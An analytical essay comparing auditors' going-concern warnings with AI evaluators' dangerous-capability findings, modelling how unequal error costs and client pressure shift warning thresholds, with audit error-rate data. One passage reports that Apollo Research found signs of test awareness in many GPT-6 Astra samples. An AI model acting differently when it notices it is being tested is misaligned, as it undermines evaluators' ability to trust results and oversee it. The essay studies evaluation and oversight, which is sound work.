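# Flagging dangerous AI capabilities when the evaluator's two possible errors carry unequal costs: lessons from auditors' going-concern opinions

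## Going-concern opinions and dangerous-capability findings

A going-concern opinion is an auditor's published statement of substantial doubt that a company will stay in business over roughly the next year. The auditor, an outside accounting firm, includes this warning in the same report as its verdict on the company's accounts. A dangerous-capability finding, a much newer kind of warning, is an evaluator's report that an AI model can, or may be able to, do something that would enable severe harm, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. Some evaluators work for the developer, the company that builds the model. Others are third-party evaluators, outside organisations that test a model or review the developer's evidence about it.

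Auditors and AI evaluators both have to decide whether to warn before they know the answer, so they can raise a false alarm or miss a real danger. The two mistakes rarely have equally serious consequences. An auditor who warns may lose the client, while one who stays quiet may be sued by investors if the company collapses. A large gap between those consequences probably affects when people warn. Researchers have spent decades measuring how auditors handle this choice. Outside testing of AI models for severe harms is only a few years old, so auditing is a reasonable place to look for clues about how AI evaluators will behave.

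### The auditor's decision

Ordinary accounts assume that the company will stay in business. A bakery lists its ovens at what it paid for them, less wear, because it expects to use them for years. If it were about to close, the relevant figure would be their resale value. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of US public companies. Under its going-concern standard, *AS 2415*, auditors assume that a company will stay in business unless significant information contradicts this. Such information usually concerns the company's ability to pay its debts as they fall due without steps such as selling substantial assets outside its normal business or restructuring its debts.

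The auditor looks ahead no more than one year from the date of the accounts, and in practice gives less than a year of warning because the audit finishes after the accounting year ends. If a company's year ends on 31 December and the auditor signs in mid-March, about nine and a half months remain. The company's managers must make their own assessment, which covers a year from the day they issue the accounts, according to *Going Concern* (2020) by the Center for Audit Quality, a US body for the audit profession. A loan due the following February therefore falls inside the managers' window and outside the auditor's, although the auditor must still check that the managers have disclosed what the accounting rules require.

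"Substantial doubt" also has two meanings. For managers, it exists when the company will probably be unable to meet its obligations within the year. For auditors, the test in AS 2415 is qualitative and sets no percentage. Two competent auditors could agree that a company has a one-in-three chance of failing and still disagree about whether to warn, without either breaking the rule. Fear of a lawsuit, or of losing the client, can therefore influence the decision.

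The procedure has three steps. First, the auditor considers whether the ordinary work of the audit has turned up signs of trouble, such as repeated losses, a default on a loan, suppliers refusing the usual credit, or the loss of a main customer. Under AS 2415, the auditor need not design any test solely to find such signs. Second, if the signs together raise substantial doubt, the auditor reviews the managers' plans for dealing with the trouble, such as selling assets, borrowing, cutting spending or raising money from shareholders. The auditor judges whether each plan would help enough and whether the company can carry it out. For example, a loan agreement may forbid the sale of a building that the managers plan to sell. Where the plans rely on forecasts, the auditor compares the company's earlier forecasts with what then happened. Third, after reviewing the plans, the auditor decides whether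 substantial doubt remains.

If substantial doubt remains, the auditor adds a titled paragraph directly after the opinion on the accounts. The paragraph must contain the terms "substantial doubt" and "going concern", and the auditor may not make the conclusion conditional, for instance by writing that there may be substantial doubt if losses continue. A company can receive both a clean opinion on its accounts and a going-concern paragraph, because the figures and notes may describe its trouble adequately. If the notes don't, the auditor can't give a clean opinion. If the managers' plans have removed the doubt, the auditor leaves the paragraph out but should still consider whether the company ought to disclose what caused the worry.

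AS 2415 also states that auditors aren't responsible for predicting the future, which matters for any attempt to grade them. A company's failure after a report with no warning, even within the year, "does not, in itself, indicate inadequate performance by the auditor". Readers also shouldn't take the absence of a warning as assurance that the company will survive. These caveats partly serve to protect a profession that gets sued, but they are also correct, because if auditors give no warning when they see a 5% chance of failure, some of those companies will still fail.

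Outside the United States, the rules are about to change. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB, 2025) released ISA 570 (Revised 2024) in April 2025 in response to corporate failures that had raised questions about auditors' work. The revised standard applies to accounting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, so it is not yet in force in early December 2026. A company with calendar-year accounts first comes under it for 2027 and should get its first report in the new form in early 2028. The UK's auditing standard-setter, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC, 2026), finalised its own version with the same date. It expects little extra work beyond the international requirements, because most of the stricter requirements were already UK practice. In the United States, according to the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*,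 staff are considering targeted amendments to AS 2415, including closer alignment with the international text.

The revision requires auditors to investigate more. The auditor must evaluate the managers' assessment in every audit, whether or not there are signs of trouble. The assessment must cover at least twelve months from the date the company approves its accounts. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *International Standard on Auditing 570 (Revised 2024), Going Concern* (2025), a national issue of the same text, also requires the auditor to look for troubling conditions before considering the managers' plans to address them. The international term for what the auditor then reports is a "material uncertainty", which depends on the size of the potential impact as well as its likelihood.

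Under the international revision, an auditor who finds no material uncertainty will normally say so under a separate heading in the report, and add that this does not guarantee the company will continue as a going concern. If a listed company's managers reached that result only through significant judgments, the report must also describe how the auditor tested their assessment. Readers can therefore see that the decision was close. AS 2415 has no such middle category. All measurements of auditors' errors so far come from before the international revision took effect.

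### The AI evaluator's decision

AI models have no equivalent of AS 2415, and the organisations that test them differ in what they study. METR, a research organisation, studies whether models could pose catastrophic risks. For OpenAI's GPT-5, it examined three ways that might happen, including AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, wrote a set of virology questions that has appeared in developers' own model reports. Apollo Research studies deceptive behaviour and whether models notice that they are being tested. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that Apollo found signs of such awareness in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. This awareness affects how far anyone can trust the other results, although it isn't a dangerous capability in the sense that matters here.

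The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is different again, since it is part of a government department. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from its first year, describes tests of whether a model helps with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, whether it can act on its own over many steps, and how well its safeguards hold. The least demanding method is a set of questions or computer tasks that software can mark. More demanding methods have an expert work with the model for a long session, or compare how well people perform a task with the model and with existing tools such as a search engine. AISI planned to start with automated tests, which take days. If the results were worrying, it would test by hand for a week or two, and if the worry persisted, it would run studies lasting several weeks. An auditor saves effort in much the same way by examining a company's rescue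 plan only after signs of trouble appear.

AISI thought the science was too young for outside evaluators to certify a system as safe. Auditors similarly caution that a report without a going-concern warning does not guarantee the company will survive, even though they, unlike AI evaluators, have a settled procedure to follow.

A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer's safety framework or a law requires stronger safeguards, so it turns a test result into a decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, a model that reaches the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws and build working exploits for them, at every level of severity, in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It is also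 Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

These definitions leave plenty to judgment, such as how many systems count as "many". AISI said it had a long-term ambition to decide in advance which test results would count as above each threshold.

Usually the developer makes the formal declaration that a model has crossed a threshold. In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes a process in which internal teams assess the model and then the safeguards. Outsiders may check that work, repeat it by other methods or supply expertise the developer lacks, but the Forum says explicitly that they don't replace the internal process. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs, the company's leaders approve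 or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

On 7 August 2026, for example, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its model Astra was Critical. A precautionary finding like this one states that a dangerous capability cannot be ruled out, but does not show that it is present. OpenAI based the finding on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments. The company tightened its security controls, paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet them, and promised that government agencies and selected safety organisations would test the model.

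Just over three weeks later, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the threshold. By then Astra had a perfect score on a public test of building exploits from known flaws. Because Astra might have seen that test's answers in training, OpenAI also built a set of 20 more recent flaws and tested the model on those. Astra used two previously unknown flaws along the way. In sessions led by experts, it built a complete attack on a well-defended browser that ended with commands running on the host computer. OpenAI named no third-party evaluator in its account of this evidence.

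Third-party evaluators did publish on the same model. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports scores on attacks against real software and hardware. The success rate on its hard challenges rose from 17% with OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to 39% with Astra, and neither model solved any challenge in the top category. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) appeared on 1 December, three months after OpenAI's declaration. With the cyber safeguards switched off, both Astra models broke through a simulated company network in which AISI had planted no way in.

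Both sets of results bear on whether Astra is Critical, but a score such as 39% doesn't settle that question, and OpenAI's framework leaves the decision to OpenAI. If the company had reached the opposite conclusion, an outside evaluator could have published its disagreement if its contract allowed that, which isn't safe to assume. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) reports that developers usually grant access to non-public information through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text of METR's GPT-5 report, a condition that METR says applied to no other report on its website.

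### How the two compare

| | Going-concern opinion | Dangerous-capability finding |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The auditor | The evaluator decides what it has found; the developer usually declares whether the model has crossed a threshold |
| Who pays | The company under audit | Often the developer, through a fee, access or both; the taxpayer in AISI's case |
| The claim | There is substantial doubt that the company will last roughly another year | The model can, or may be able to, do something that would enable severe harm |
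| When anyone can check it | About a year after the date of the accounts | No fixed date |
| Who reads it | Investors, lenders and others who use the accounts | The developer, and governments and the public if the evaluator publishes |

A court filing settles whether a company failed within the year, but no comparable event shows whether a model could have helped build a weapon. The law requires auditors' reports on public companies, and auditors sign thousands of them a year under common standards. By contrast, according to the Frontier Model Forum, few organisations can do rigorous third-party assessments of AI models, and there are no technical standards to make their results comparable. Laws that require outside audits of developers are only starting to appear. Another difference is that an auditor issues an opinion, while an AI evaluator often only advises the developer, which may decide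 otherwise even when the evaluator is right.

A false alarm is a warning about a problem that does not exist, and a miss is a failure to warn about one that does. In auditing, a false alarm is a going-concern opinion on a company that survives, and a miss is a report without that opinion on a company that fails. Audit researchers call these type I and type II errors, respectively.

This way of counting is harsher than the auditing standards. Suppose an auditor warns about 100 companies, each with a 40% chance of failing. About 60 will survive, and a researcher will record those as false alarms, even though the doubt was reasonable in every case. The label describes the outcome and doesn't by itself show that the auditor made a mistake. Misses should be interpreted with the same care, for the reason given in AS 2415.

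Whether a dangerous-capability finding is correct depends on what the AI model can do, regardless of whether anyone has used it to do harm. A finding that a model can help make a pathogen is a false alarm if the model can't, but not merely because nobody ever tries. Precautionary findings are harder to classify this way. If OpenAI's later tests had shown that Astra lacked the capability, the company's August statement would still have been true, because at that point it couldn't rule the capability out. Anyone counting evaluators' errors would have to decide whether to treat the statement as a warning about the capability or as an honest report of uncertainty.

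Researchers can estimate auditors' error rates because both the warnings and the bankruptcies are on public record. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) measured how much AI developers disclose about their tests. It scored three developers' model reports from spring 2025 against STREAM, a list of what a report on chemical and biological tests ought to contain. OpenAI's report on its o3 model at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, no test got beyond 5 of 19. These scores don't measure how often a third-party evaluator holds back a warning, or how often its warnings are right, which is what audit researchers have measured for auditors. Applying the audit results to AI evaluators therefore rests on analogy, and each result has to be checked against the differences in the table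 before it is applied.

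## How unequal costs move the reporting threshold

Auditors and AI evaluators each need a reporting threshold, the probability of danger above which they issue a warning, and no standard sets a figure for either. Simple algebra shows what threshold an evaluator would choose if it only wanted to minimize its own costs. Most evaluators care about other things too, but the algebra still shows whether those costs would raise or lower the threshold.

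### The basic rule

Let p be the probability the evaluator assigns, after testing, to the model having the dangerous capability. Let Ca be the evaluator's own cost from a false alarm, and Cb its own cost from a miss. These costs include lost fees, lost access, legal bills and damage to its reputation.

If the evaluator warns, there is a 1 − p chance that the warning is a false alarm, so the expected cost is (1 − p)Ca. If it stays silent, there is a p chance of a miss, so the expected cost is pCb. Warning is cheaper when (1 − p)Ca is less than pCb, which rearranges to:

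p > Ca / (Ca + Cb)

The right-hand side is the reporting threshold, which depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 10%, and an evaluator who puts the probability of danger at 30% should warn. If a false alarm costs five times as much as a miss, the threshold is about 83%, and an evaluator with the same estimate should not.

*Audit Reporting for Going-Concern Uncertainty* (Carson et al., 2013), a review of research on auditors, makes this cost-ratio argument for going-concern opinions. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies the same formula to allocating donated kidneys, and *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) applies it to approval decisions in manufacturing.

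Ca and Cb are differences between the cost of being wrong and the cost of being right. Ca is how much more a warning costs than silence when there is no danger, and Cb is how much more silence costs than a warning when there is. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* derives the rule in this more general form.

A correct warning can also cost an evaluator money. If a developer drops its evaluator after any warning, right or wrong, the lost business raises Ca and lowers Cb. Auditors lose a little less from a correct warning, because a company that fails would have stopped paying them anyway. A developer with a dangerous model usually stays in business and can take its next model to another evaluator.

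### Adding an imperfect test

To estimate p, the evaluator starts with a prior probability π that the model is dangerous and revises it after seeing test results. Signal detection theory, which researchers developed in the 1950s and have since applied to tasks such as detecting faint sounds and screening baggage, describes how to combine the prior with those results.

Suppose the test produces a single score, x. Among models without the capability, scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Among models with it, the curve has the same shape but a mean of d. If d is 0, the score can't distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones, and as d grows, the two curves overlap less and the test separates the two groups better.

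The height of the "dangerous" curve at x, divided by the height of the "harmless" curve, is exp(dx − d²/2). This likelihood ratio measures how strongly the score points to danger. Bayes' rule multiplies it by the prior odds, π/(1 − π), to get the new odds of danger. In terms of odds, the basic rule is to warn when p/(1 − p) exceeds Ca/Cb. The evaluator should therefore warn when:

exp(dx − d²/2) > (1 − π)Ca / (πCb)

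Taking logarithms turns this into a cut-off on the score itself:

x > d/2 + (1/d) × ln[(1 − π)Ca / (πCb)]

Suppose d = 1.5 and the prior is 0.2, so one in five models that reach the evaluator is dangerous. If the two errors carry equal costs, the term in square brackets is 4. Dividing its logarithm, 1.386, by d gives 0.924, and adding d/2 gives a cut-off of 1.67. Harmless models score above this cut-off about 5% of the time. Dangerous models, which score 1.5 on average, fall below it 57% of the time.

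The table repeats the calculation for three cost ratios. The last two columns show how many errors to expect among 1,000 models, of which 200 are dangerous.

| Evaluator's costs | Reporting threshold | Score cut-off | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | False alarms per 1,000 | Misses per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A miss costs nine times as much | 0.10 | 0.21 | 42% | 10% | 334 | 20 |
| Equal | 0.50 | 1.67 | 5% | 57% | 38 | 114 |
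| A false alarm costs five times as much | 0.83 | 2.75 | 0.3% | 89% | 2 | 179 |

These numbers are illustrative, and a real evaluation produces many results that don't reduce neatly to one score. But the same test on the same models misses either a tenth or nearly nine-tenths of the dangerous ones, depending only on what the errors cost the evaluator.

Even with equal costs, the evaluator in the example misses more than half of the dangerous models, because such models are uncommon and the test is mediocre. A high miss rate therefore doesn't prove that an evaluator is protecting itself.

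### Liability can be lopsided in either direction

Liability is lopsided when one of the two errors costs the auditor or evaluator much more than the other. In *An analysis of auditors' going-concern reporting accuracy in private firms*, Hardies, Vandenhaute and Breesch (2018) consider a miss (giving no warning before a company fails) arguably the more expensive error for auditors. But they expect the balance to shift where most companies are privately owned, because lawsuits and reputation matter less there. An auditor in such a market has little to fear from a miss and a strong incentive to keep the client happy.

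AI evaluators could end up on either side too. An evaluator that depends on a developer for access and is unlikely to be sued is near the bottom row of the table, while one that expects a ruinous lawsuit after a disaster is near the top.

It is less clear whether people actually adjust their thresholds this way. In *Threshold adjustment in response to asymmetric loss functions*, Davis and Ashton (2002) gave experienced auditors two cases based on real companies, one more troubled than the other, and inferred each threshold from the auditors' probability estimates and disclosure decisions. The thresholds were lower for the more troubled company, which Davis and Ashton attribute to unequal costs. That explanation holds only if the auditors saw a miss as worse, relative to a false alarm, for the more troubled company, because a higher p alone doesn't change the threshold in the formula. When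 some auditors stated their thresholds directly, the drop disappeared. Asking evaluators what threshold they use may therefore give the wrong answer.

*The impact of expected outcomes on going-concern opinions* reports contrary evidence. Auditors, bankers and insolvency practitioners all considered it worse to pass a company that would fail than to doubt a healthy one, but these views did not correlate significantly with their going-concern opinions. Landy reports that people in laboratory detection tasks typically move their cut-off in the right direction when the payoffs become unequal, but not as far as the theory predicts. The formula probably predicts the direction of a shift better than its size.

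### A lower threshold is not a better test

Changing the costs, for instance through liability, reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the evaluator needs a test with a larger d. If d doubles from 1.5 to 3 in the equal-cost case, false alarms fall from 5% to 2% and misses from 57% to 15%.

Hardies and colleagues make the same distinction for auditors. An auditor can miss fewer failures just by warning more often, which makes it more conservative but not more accurate. They therefore check whether auditors with fewer misses also have more false alarms.

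In *The Auditor's Going-Concern Opinion Decision*, Ryu and Roh studied 1,332 companies that were in financial trouble between 1997 and 1999 but did not go bankrupt. The largest audit firms were less likely to warn about these companies, which Ryu and Roh interpret as a sign that those firms had a higher threshold for warning. But the firms may instead have been better at judging which companies would survive. Telling these explanations apart would also require data on how often the firms failed to warn about companies that did go bankrupt.

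Skill can also change how often someone gives a warning. David Chan, Matthew Gentzkow and Chuan Yu studied radiologists' decisions in more than 4 million possible cases of pneumonia. Differences in skill accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in missed cases, according to SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute. Radiologists seem to regard a miss as worse than a false alarm, and Microeconomic Insights' *The role of diagnostic skill* explains that less skilled radiologists therefore diagnose pneumonia in more patients.

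The model similarly shows that poor tests push evaluators towards the decision they would have made without testing. If a test is worthless, the evaluator has only its prior to go on. In the worked example, the prior of 0.2 is above the 0.10 threshold, so an evaluator that mainly fears misses would warn about every AI model. An evaluator with a threshold of 0.50 or 0.83 would never warn.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows how much more reassurance evaluators get from a test that better separates unsafe models from acceptable ones. In red-teaming, evaluators deliberately try to make a model misbehave. If a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, its failure against a new model lowers the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. Getting the same reassurance from a fixed list of prompts would take about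 4,400 prompts with no harmful answer, if unsafe models give one in every 1,000 prompts and acceptable models half as often. But if the campaign succeeds against 90% of both kinds of model, its failure is no evidence that the new model is acceptable. Kaur's rates are illustrative, and measuring them for a real procedure requires a model known to have the capability.

### The evaluator's costs and everyone else's

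The threshold that is best for the evaluator can be bad for the public. Suppose a miss harms the public nine times as much as a false alarm, but a false alarm harms the evaluator five times as much as a miss. The evaluator would then choose a threshold of 0.83, although 0.10 would be best for the public.

If each false alarm counts as one unit of social harm and each miss as nine, the evaluator's chosen threshold produces about 1,610 units of harm per 1,000 models, compared with about 510 at the socially best threshold. Warning about every model without testing would produce 800, about half the harm of testing carefully and then keeping quiet. This shows how badly incentives can waste a useful test, though warning about every model isn't a serious proposal, because people would soon ignore the warnings.

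The mismatch can also produce too many warnings. If society considers the two errors equally bad, but an evaluator who fears lawsuits treats a miss as nine times as costly as a false alarm, total errors rise from about 151 to 353 per 1,000 models.

A better test partly makes up for bad incentives. With d = 3, the reluctant evaluator in the first example would cause about 560 units of harm, not much more than a well-motivated evaluator would cause with the weaker test. Motives other than money also help, because people who took the job out of worry about AI will count some of the harm to society as their own.

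Kaur's version of the rule uses something closer to society's costs, comparing the release of an unsafe model with an unnecessary delay. If a regulator considers the release 100 times as costly and starts with even odds that the model is dangerous, it should want a clean test result to cut those odds a hundredfold. This takes 915 prompts if a dangerous model's harm rate is 1% and an acceptable model's is half that. If the dangerous rate is 0.01% and the acceptable rate is again half, it takes 92,097. An evaluator that bears little of the cost of an unsafe release has no financial reason to pay for the extra prompts, so its private costs may affect the quality of the test as well as the threshold.

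### Precautionary findings and refusals

An evaluator doesn't have to choose between a full warning and silence. It can issue a precautionary finding, as OpenAI did when it said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. Let R be what such a finding costs the evaluator, whatever the truth turns out to be. It is cheaper than silence when R is less than pCb, and cheaper than a full warning when R is less than (1 − p)Ca. A precautionary finding is therefore the cheapest choice when:

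R/Cb < p < 1 − R/Ca

If R is too high, no value of p satisfies both conditions. When the two errors cost the same, R has to be less than half the cost of an error.

Computer scientists know the equal-cost version as Chow's rule, which *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out for programs that may decline to classify a case. If declining costs a fifth as much as an error, the program should decline whenever the probability is between 20% and 80%. Unequal costs shift this range. If R is 0.5, an evaluator with Ca = 1 and Cb = 9 would issue precautionary findings between about 6% and 50%. With Ca = 5 and Cb = 1, the range is 50% to 90%. An evaluator who fears false alarms would therefore say only that it can't rule the danger out, even when it thinks the danger is more likely than not.

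Precautionary findings replace some full warnings as well as some cases of no warning. In the worked example with equal costs, if a precautionary finding costs a quarter as much as an error, the number of the 200 dangerous models that get no warning falls from 114 to 58. The number that get a full warning also falls, from 86 to 36, and the other 106 get precautionary findings. Whether the public is better off depends on what follows a precautionary finding. Little is lost if it leads to the same safeguards as a full warning.

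If an evaluator faces almost no penalty for issuing these findings, it will rarely issue any other kind. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) addresses a similar problem in software by limiting how often the program may decline to classify a case. Overusing such findings can also damage an evaluator's credibility. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, discusses whether assessors should give developers bad scores for withholding access. Bad scores give developers a reason to share information, but readers can then no longer take the scores at face value. AI Lab Watch, a website that rated developers, initially marked Google down on security because it had disclosed little. Some people at Google DeepMind then considered the ratings less credible.

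US auditors have less room for this kind of statement, because AS 2415 forbids conditional conclusions. They can still refuse a job or resign, as AI evaluators can. An evaluator usually decides whether to refuse before it has any test results, so it has to compare the value of the job with the expected cost of its errors. If a false alarm costs 1 unit, that expected cost in the worked example is about 0.15 per model when a miss also costs 1 unit, and about 0.51 when a miss costs 9. An evaluator that values the job at 0.3 after expenses would accept in the first case and refuse in the second. Heavier liability for misses can therefore lead some evaluators to warn more readily and others not to test at all.

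Resigning after the tests works more like a precautionary finding, but with different consequences for the evaluator. If resigning harms the evaluator less than issuing such a finding, it will prefer to resign, and outsiders may learn nothing about why it left.

### When the client can go elsewhere

The calculations so far treat the evaluator's costs as fixed, but a client that expects a bad report can replace the evaluator. Matsumura, Subramanyam and Tucker (1997), in *Strategic Auditor Behavior and Going-Concern Decisions*, analyse this as a game in which a company may avoid a going-concern opinion by switching auditors. The more credible the threat of dismissal, the less willing the current auditor is to warn. The auditor is also less willing to warn when the warning itself is more likely to help cause the company to fail, and the company then has more reason to switch.

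A much simpler calculation shows why the threat matters. Suppose a false alarm costs an AI evaluator 1 unit apart from any lost business, a miss costs 9, and losing the developer as a client costs 5. Let s be the chance that the developer leaves after hearing that a warning is coming. The cost of a false alarm becomes 1 + 5s. A correct warning risks losing the client too, so the extra cost of a miss falls to 9 − 5s. The threshold is then:

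(1 + 5s) / 10

The threshold is 0.10 if the developer never leaves and 0.60 if it always leaves. Between these two cases, the miss rate in the worked example rises from 10% to 67%, although the penalty for a miss is the same. For an auditor whose failing client would have disappeared anyway, the same figures give a threshold of 0.40.

A client's decision to switch auditors depends on what it expects the next one to say. In Matsumura and colleagues' model, companies are more willing to switch when auditors' judgments are more likely to differ. Opinion shopping, choosing or replacing an auditor or evaluator to get a more favourable report, works best when tests are noisy. In the equal-cost example, one evaluator misses a dangerous model 57% of the time. If the developer can try a second evaluator whose test errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them misses it is 81%.

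The 1997 model also predicts that auditors will warn less often when their forecasts are less accurate. The same researchers tested the model in a laboratory in *Going-concern judgments* (Matsumura, Subramanyam and Tucker, 2003). Participants playing auditors told their clients what they forecast and what opinion they intended to give, and the clients could then switch auditors. As the model predicted, auditors warned less often and clients switched more often when a warning could help cause the failure it predicted. Less accurate forecasts also made clients switch more often, but did not make auditors warn less often. Some participants seemed to be avoiding losses, taking risks or playing against their opponent instead of following the model's best strategy.

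A public company that leaves its auditor must find another, who may reach the same conclusion. An AI developer often has no legal duty to get an outside evaluation, so it can leave its evaluator without finding another, which makes its threat to leave more credible.

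## How often auditors' going-concern opinions turn out wrong

Carson and colleagues, whose 2013 review made the cost-ratio argument for auditors, also tracked US companies after their audits for 2000 to 2010. The data cover 88,359 company-years (one company in one year), of which 396 were followed by a bankruptcy filing within a year. Auditors had issued going-concern warnings for 60.10% of the companies that went bankrupt and 15.71% of those that didn't. Of the companies that received a warning, 98.31% did not file for bankruptcy within the year.

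Auditors warned about three in five of the companies that went bankrupt, but fewer than one in fifty of their warnings came true. Converting the percentages into numbers of companies shows how both figures can be right.

| | Filed for bankruptcy within a year | Did not file | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 238 | 13,819 | 14,057 |
| No warning | 158 | 74,144 | 74,302 |
| Total | 396 | 87,963 | 88,359 |

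Surviving companies outnumbered bankrupt ones by 222 to 1, so auditors who warned about even a modest share of the survivors gave far more false alarms than correct warnings.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The base rate, the share of all company-years that ended in bankruptcy, was 0.45%, or odds of 1 to 222. Auditors were 3.83 times as likely to warn about a company that went bankrupt as about one that didn't (60.10 divided by 15.71). Multiplying the base-rate odds by this likelihood ratio gives odds of 0.017 for a company with a warning, or a probability of about 1.7%. For a company without a warning, the probability was 0.21%. A warning therefore meant that bankruptcy was about eight times as likely, but about 98% of companies with a warning did not go bankrupt within the year.

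Even much better auditors would score badly on this measure. If they had warned about 90% of the bankrupt companies and only 5% of the survivors, 92.5% of the companies with a warning would still have survived, because so few companies went bankrupt. A warning is more likely to be correct when the danger is more common. For an AI evaluator whose prior is one in five, as in the earlier worked example, a likelihood ratio of 3.83 would make a warning correct 49% of the time.

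Audit researchers use "type I error rate" for both the share of survivors that had a warning (15.71% here) and the share of warnings that didn't come true (98.31%). Below, as in the worked example, "false-alarm rate" means the share of survivors that had a warning.

### First warnings and repeat warnings

Studies of first-time warnings, or of companies already in trouble, tend to find that 80% to 90% of warned companies survive the year, rather than 98%. For example, *Are going-concern issues disclosed in audit reports associated with subsequent bankruptcy?* examined 2,921 first-time opinions in the United States from 1999 to 2015. Within a year, 16.8% of the companies went bankrupt, about ten times the rate in Carson's data.

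Part of the reason is that most warnings are repeats. According to *Going concern opinions*, a report from the software company Ideagen, more than 70% of US going-concern opinions for the 2025 financial year repeated a warning from the year before. A company that has survived a year under a warning has shown that it can keep operating despite its troubles, at least for a while. A young drug developer, for instance, may lose money every year and keep raising more from shareholders. If it gets five warnings in a row and survives, it adds five false alarms to a count of all warnings but only one to a count of first warnings.

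Repeat warnings can't explain the whole gap, though. If three in ten warnings are first warnings, and 16.8% of those precede a bankruptcy, then at least 5% of all warnings should precede one, even if no company with a repeat warning fails. The samples must differ in other ways too. The 2,921 first warnings average about 170 a year, but auditors issued 535 for 2022 alone, according to Bloomberg Law's *Auditor ‘Going Concern’ Warnings Spike Among Troubled Companies* (2023). The study of first warnings may therefore have left out many small companies, or used a fuller record of bankruptcies.

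Studies that include only distressed companies have a higher base rate of failure. If 5% of such companies fail within a year, a likelihood ratio of 3.83 means that 83% of those with a warning will survive the year. The ratio is probably lower in these samples, because auditors warn about distressed survivors more often than about healthy companies.

Warnings have become more common since Carson's data ended. Auditors issued them for 15.9% of company-years in that sample. Bloomberg Law's figures, which include foreign companies that report to US regulators, are 21.6% for 2021 and 24.3% for 2022. Ideagen's *SEDAR and Canadian exchanges going concern opinions* gives a US rate of 20% for the 2024 financial year. Rates vary widely between companies. In Ideagen's US data, size was the strongest indicator of risk, and life sciences was the industry with the highest rate.

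### When a company counts as failed

Carson's count includes only bankruptcy filings and stops after a year. Nogler (1995) followed 157 companies with going-concern opinions until their cases were resolved. If a company goes bankrupt in the third year after the opinion, a one-year count records a false alarm, but the auditor's doubt looks justified with longer tracking. Researchers also have to decide how to treat a company that avoids court by selling itself cheaply or persuading its lenders to accept less than it owes.

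In Dutch data, the share of going-concern opinions followed by bankruptcy depends heavily on the time limit used. In *Accountability under pressure*, Bosman matched bankruptcies with a regulator's survey of all audit firms licensed for statutory audits. Auditors issued 2,716 going-concern opinions for 2012 to 2018. Of the companies that received them, 20 went bankrupt within 12 months of the date of their accounts, another 103 in the second year and 90 in the third. This share therefore rises from 0.7% after one year to 7.8% after three.

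The one-year test is especially harsh here because the year starts at the date of the accounts. The bankrupt companies that filed accounts for their last year took 295 days on average to do so, which leaves a warning published that late only ten weeks to prove correct.

How often auditors appear to miss a bankruptcy also depends on the type of bankruptcy. In the United States, a company that files for Chapter 7 bankruptcy is liquidated, while one that files for Chapter 11 usually tries to reorganise and stay in business. Foster, Shastri and Barney (2019), in *An analysis of Chapter 11 and Chapter 7 bankruptcy filings*, studied public companies that filed from 2008 to 2012. The Chapter 7 companies were in significantly worse condition, and auditors were more likely to have warned about them. A study that counts only liquidations will therefore find that auditors missed a smaller share of bankruptcies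 than a study that counts both types.

### Failures without a warning

Auditors still seem to miss many large failures. Nearly half of the 20 largest public companies that filed for bankruptcy in 2023 had no going-concern warning from either their managers or their auditors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nearly Half of 2023’s Biggest Bankruptcies Lacked Key Warnings* (2024). The retailer Party City and the drugstore chain Rite Aid, for example, disclosed financial problems but not substantial doubt about surviving another year. The share of companies without a warning is close to the 40% miss rate in Carson's data, and with only 20 companies the difference could easily be chance.

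The UK figure is worse. *Reward for Failure*, by Brackley, Jabbour and colleagues, examined the last audit reports of the 250 largest publicly traded companies that went into liquidation between 2010 and 2022, and found that three in four contained no going-concern warning. Among the Big Four, the world's largest audit firms, KPMG had warned about 38% of its failed clients, Deloitte 36%, PwC 23% and EY 20%. Other firms had warned about 17%.

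These numbers don't rank the audit firms fairly. Brackley and colleagues point out that Deloitte's and KPMG's failed clients were in visibly weaker condition, so their auditors had more reason to warn. Only 40% of the 250 companies had reported a loss in their last accounts. The stronger evidence comes from 39 companies that had both made a loss and owed more than they owned. Auditors warned about 20 of them, and it is hard to see why they didn't warn about the other 19.

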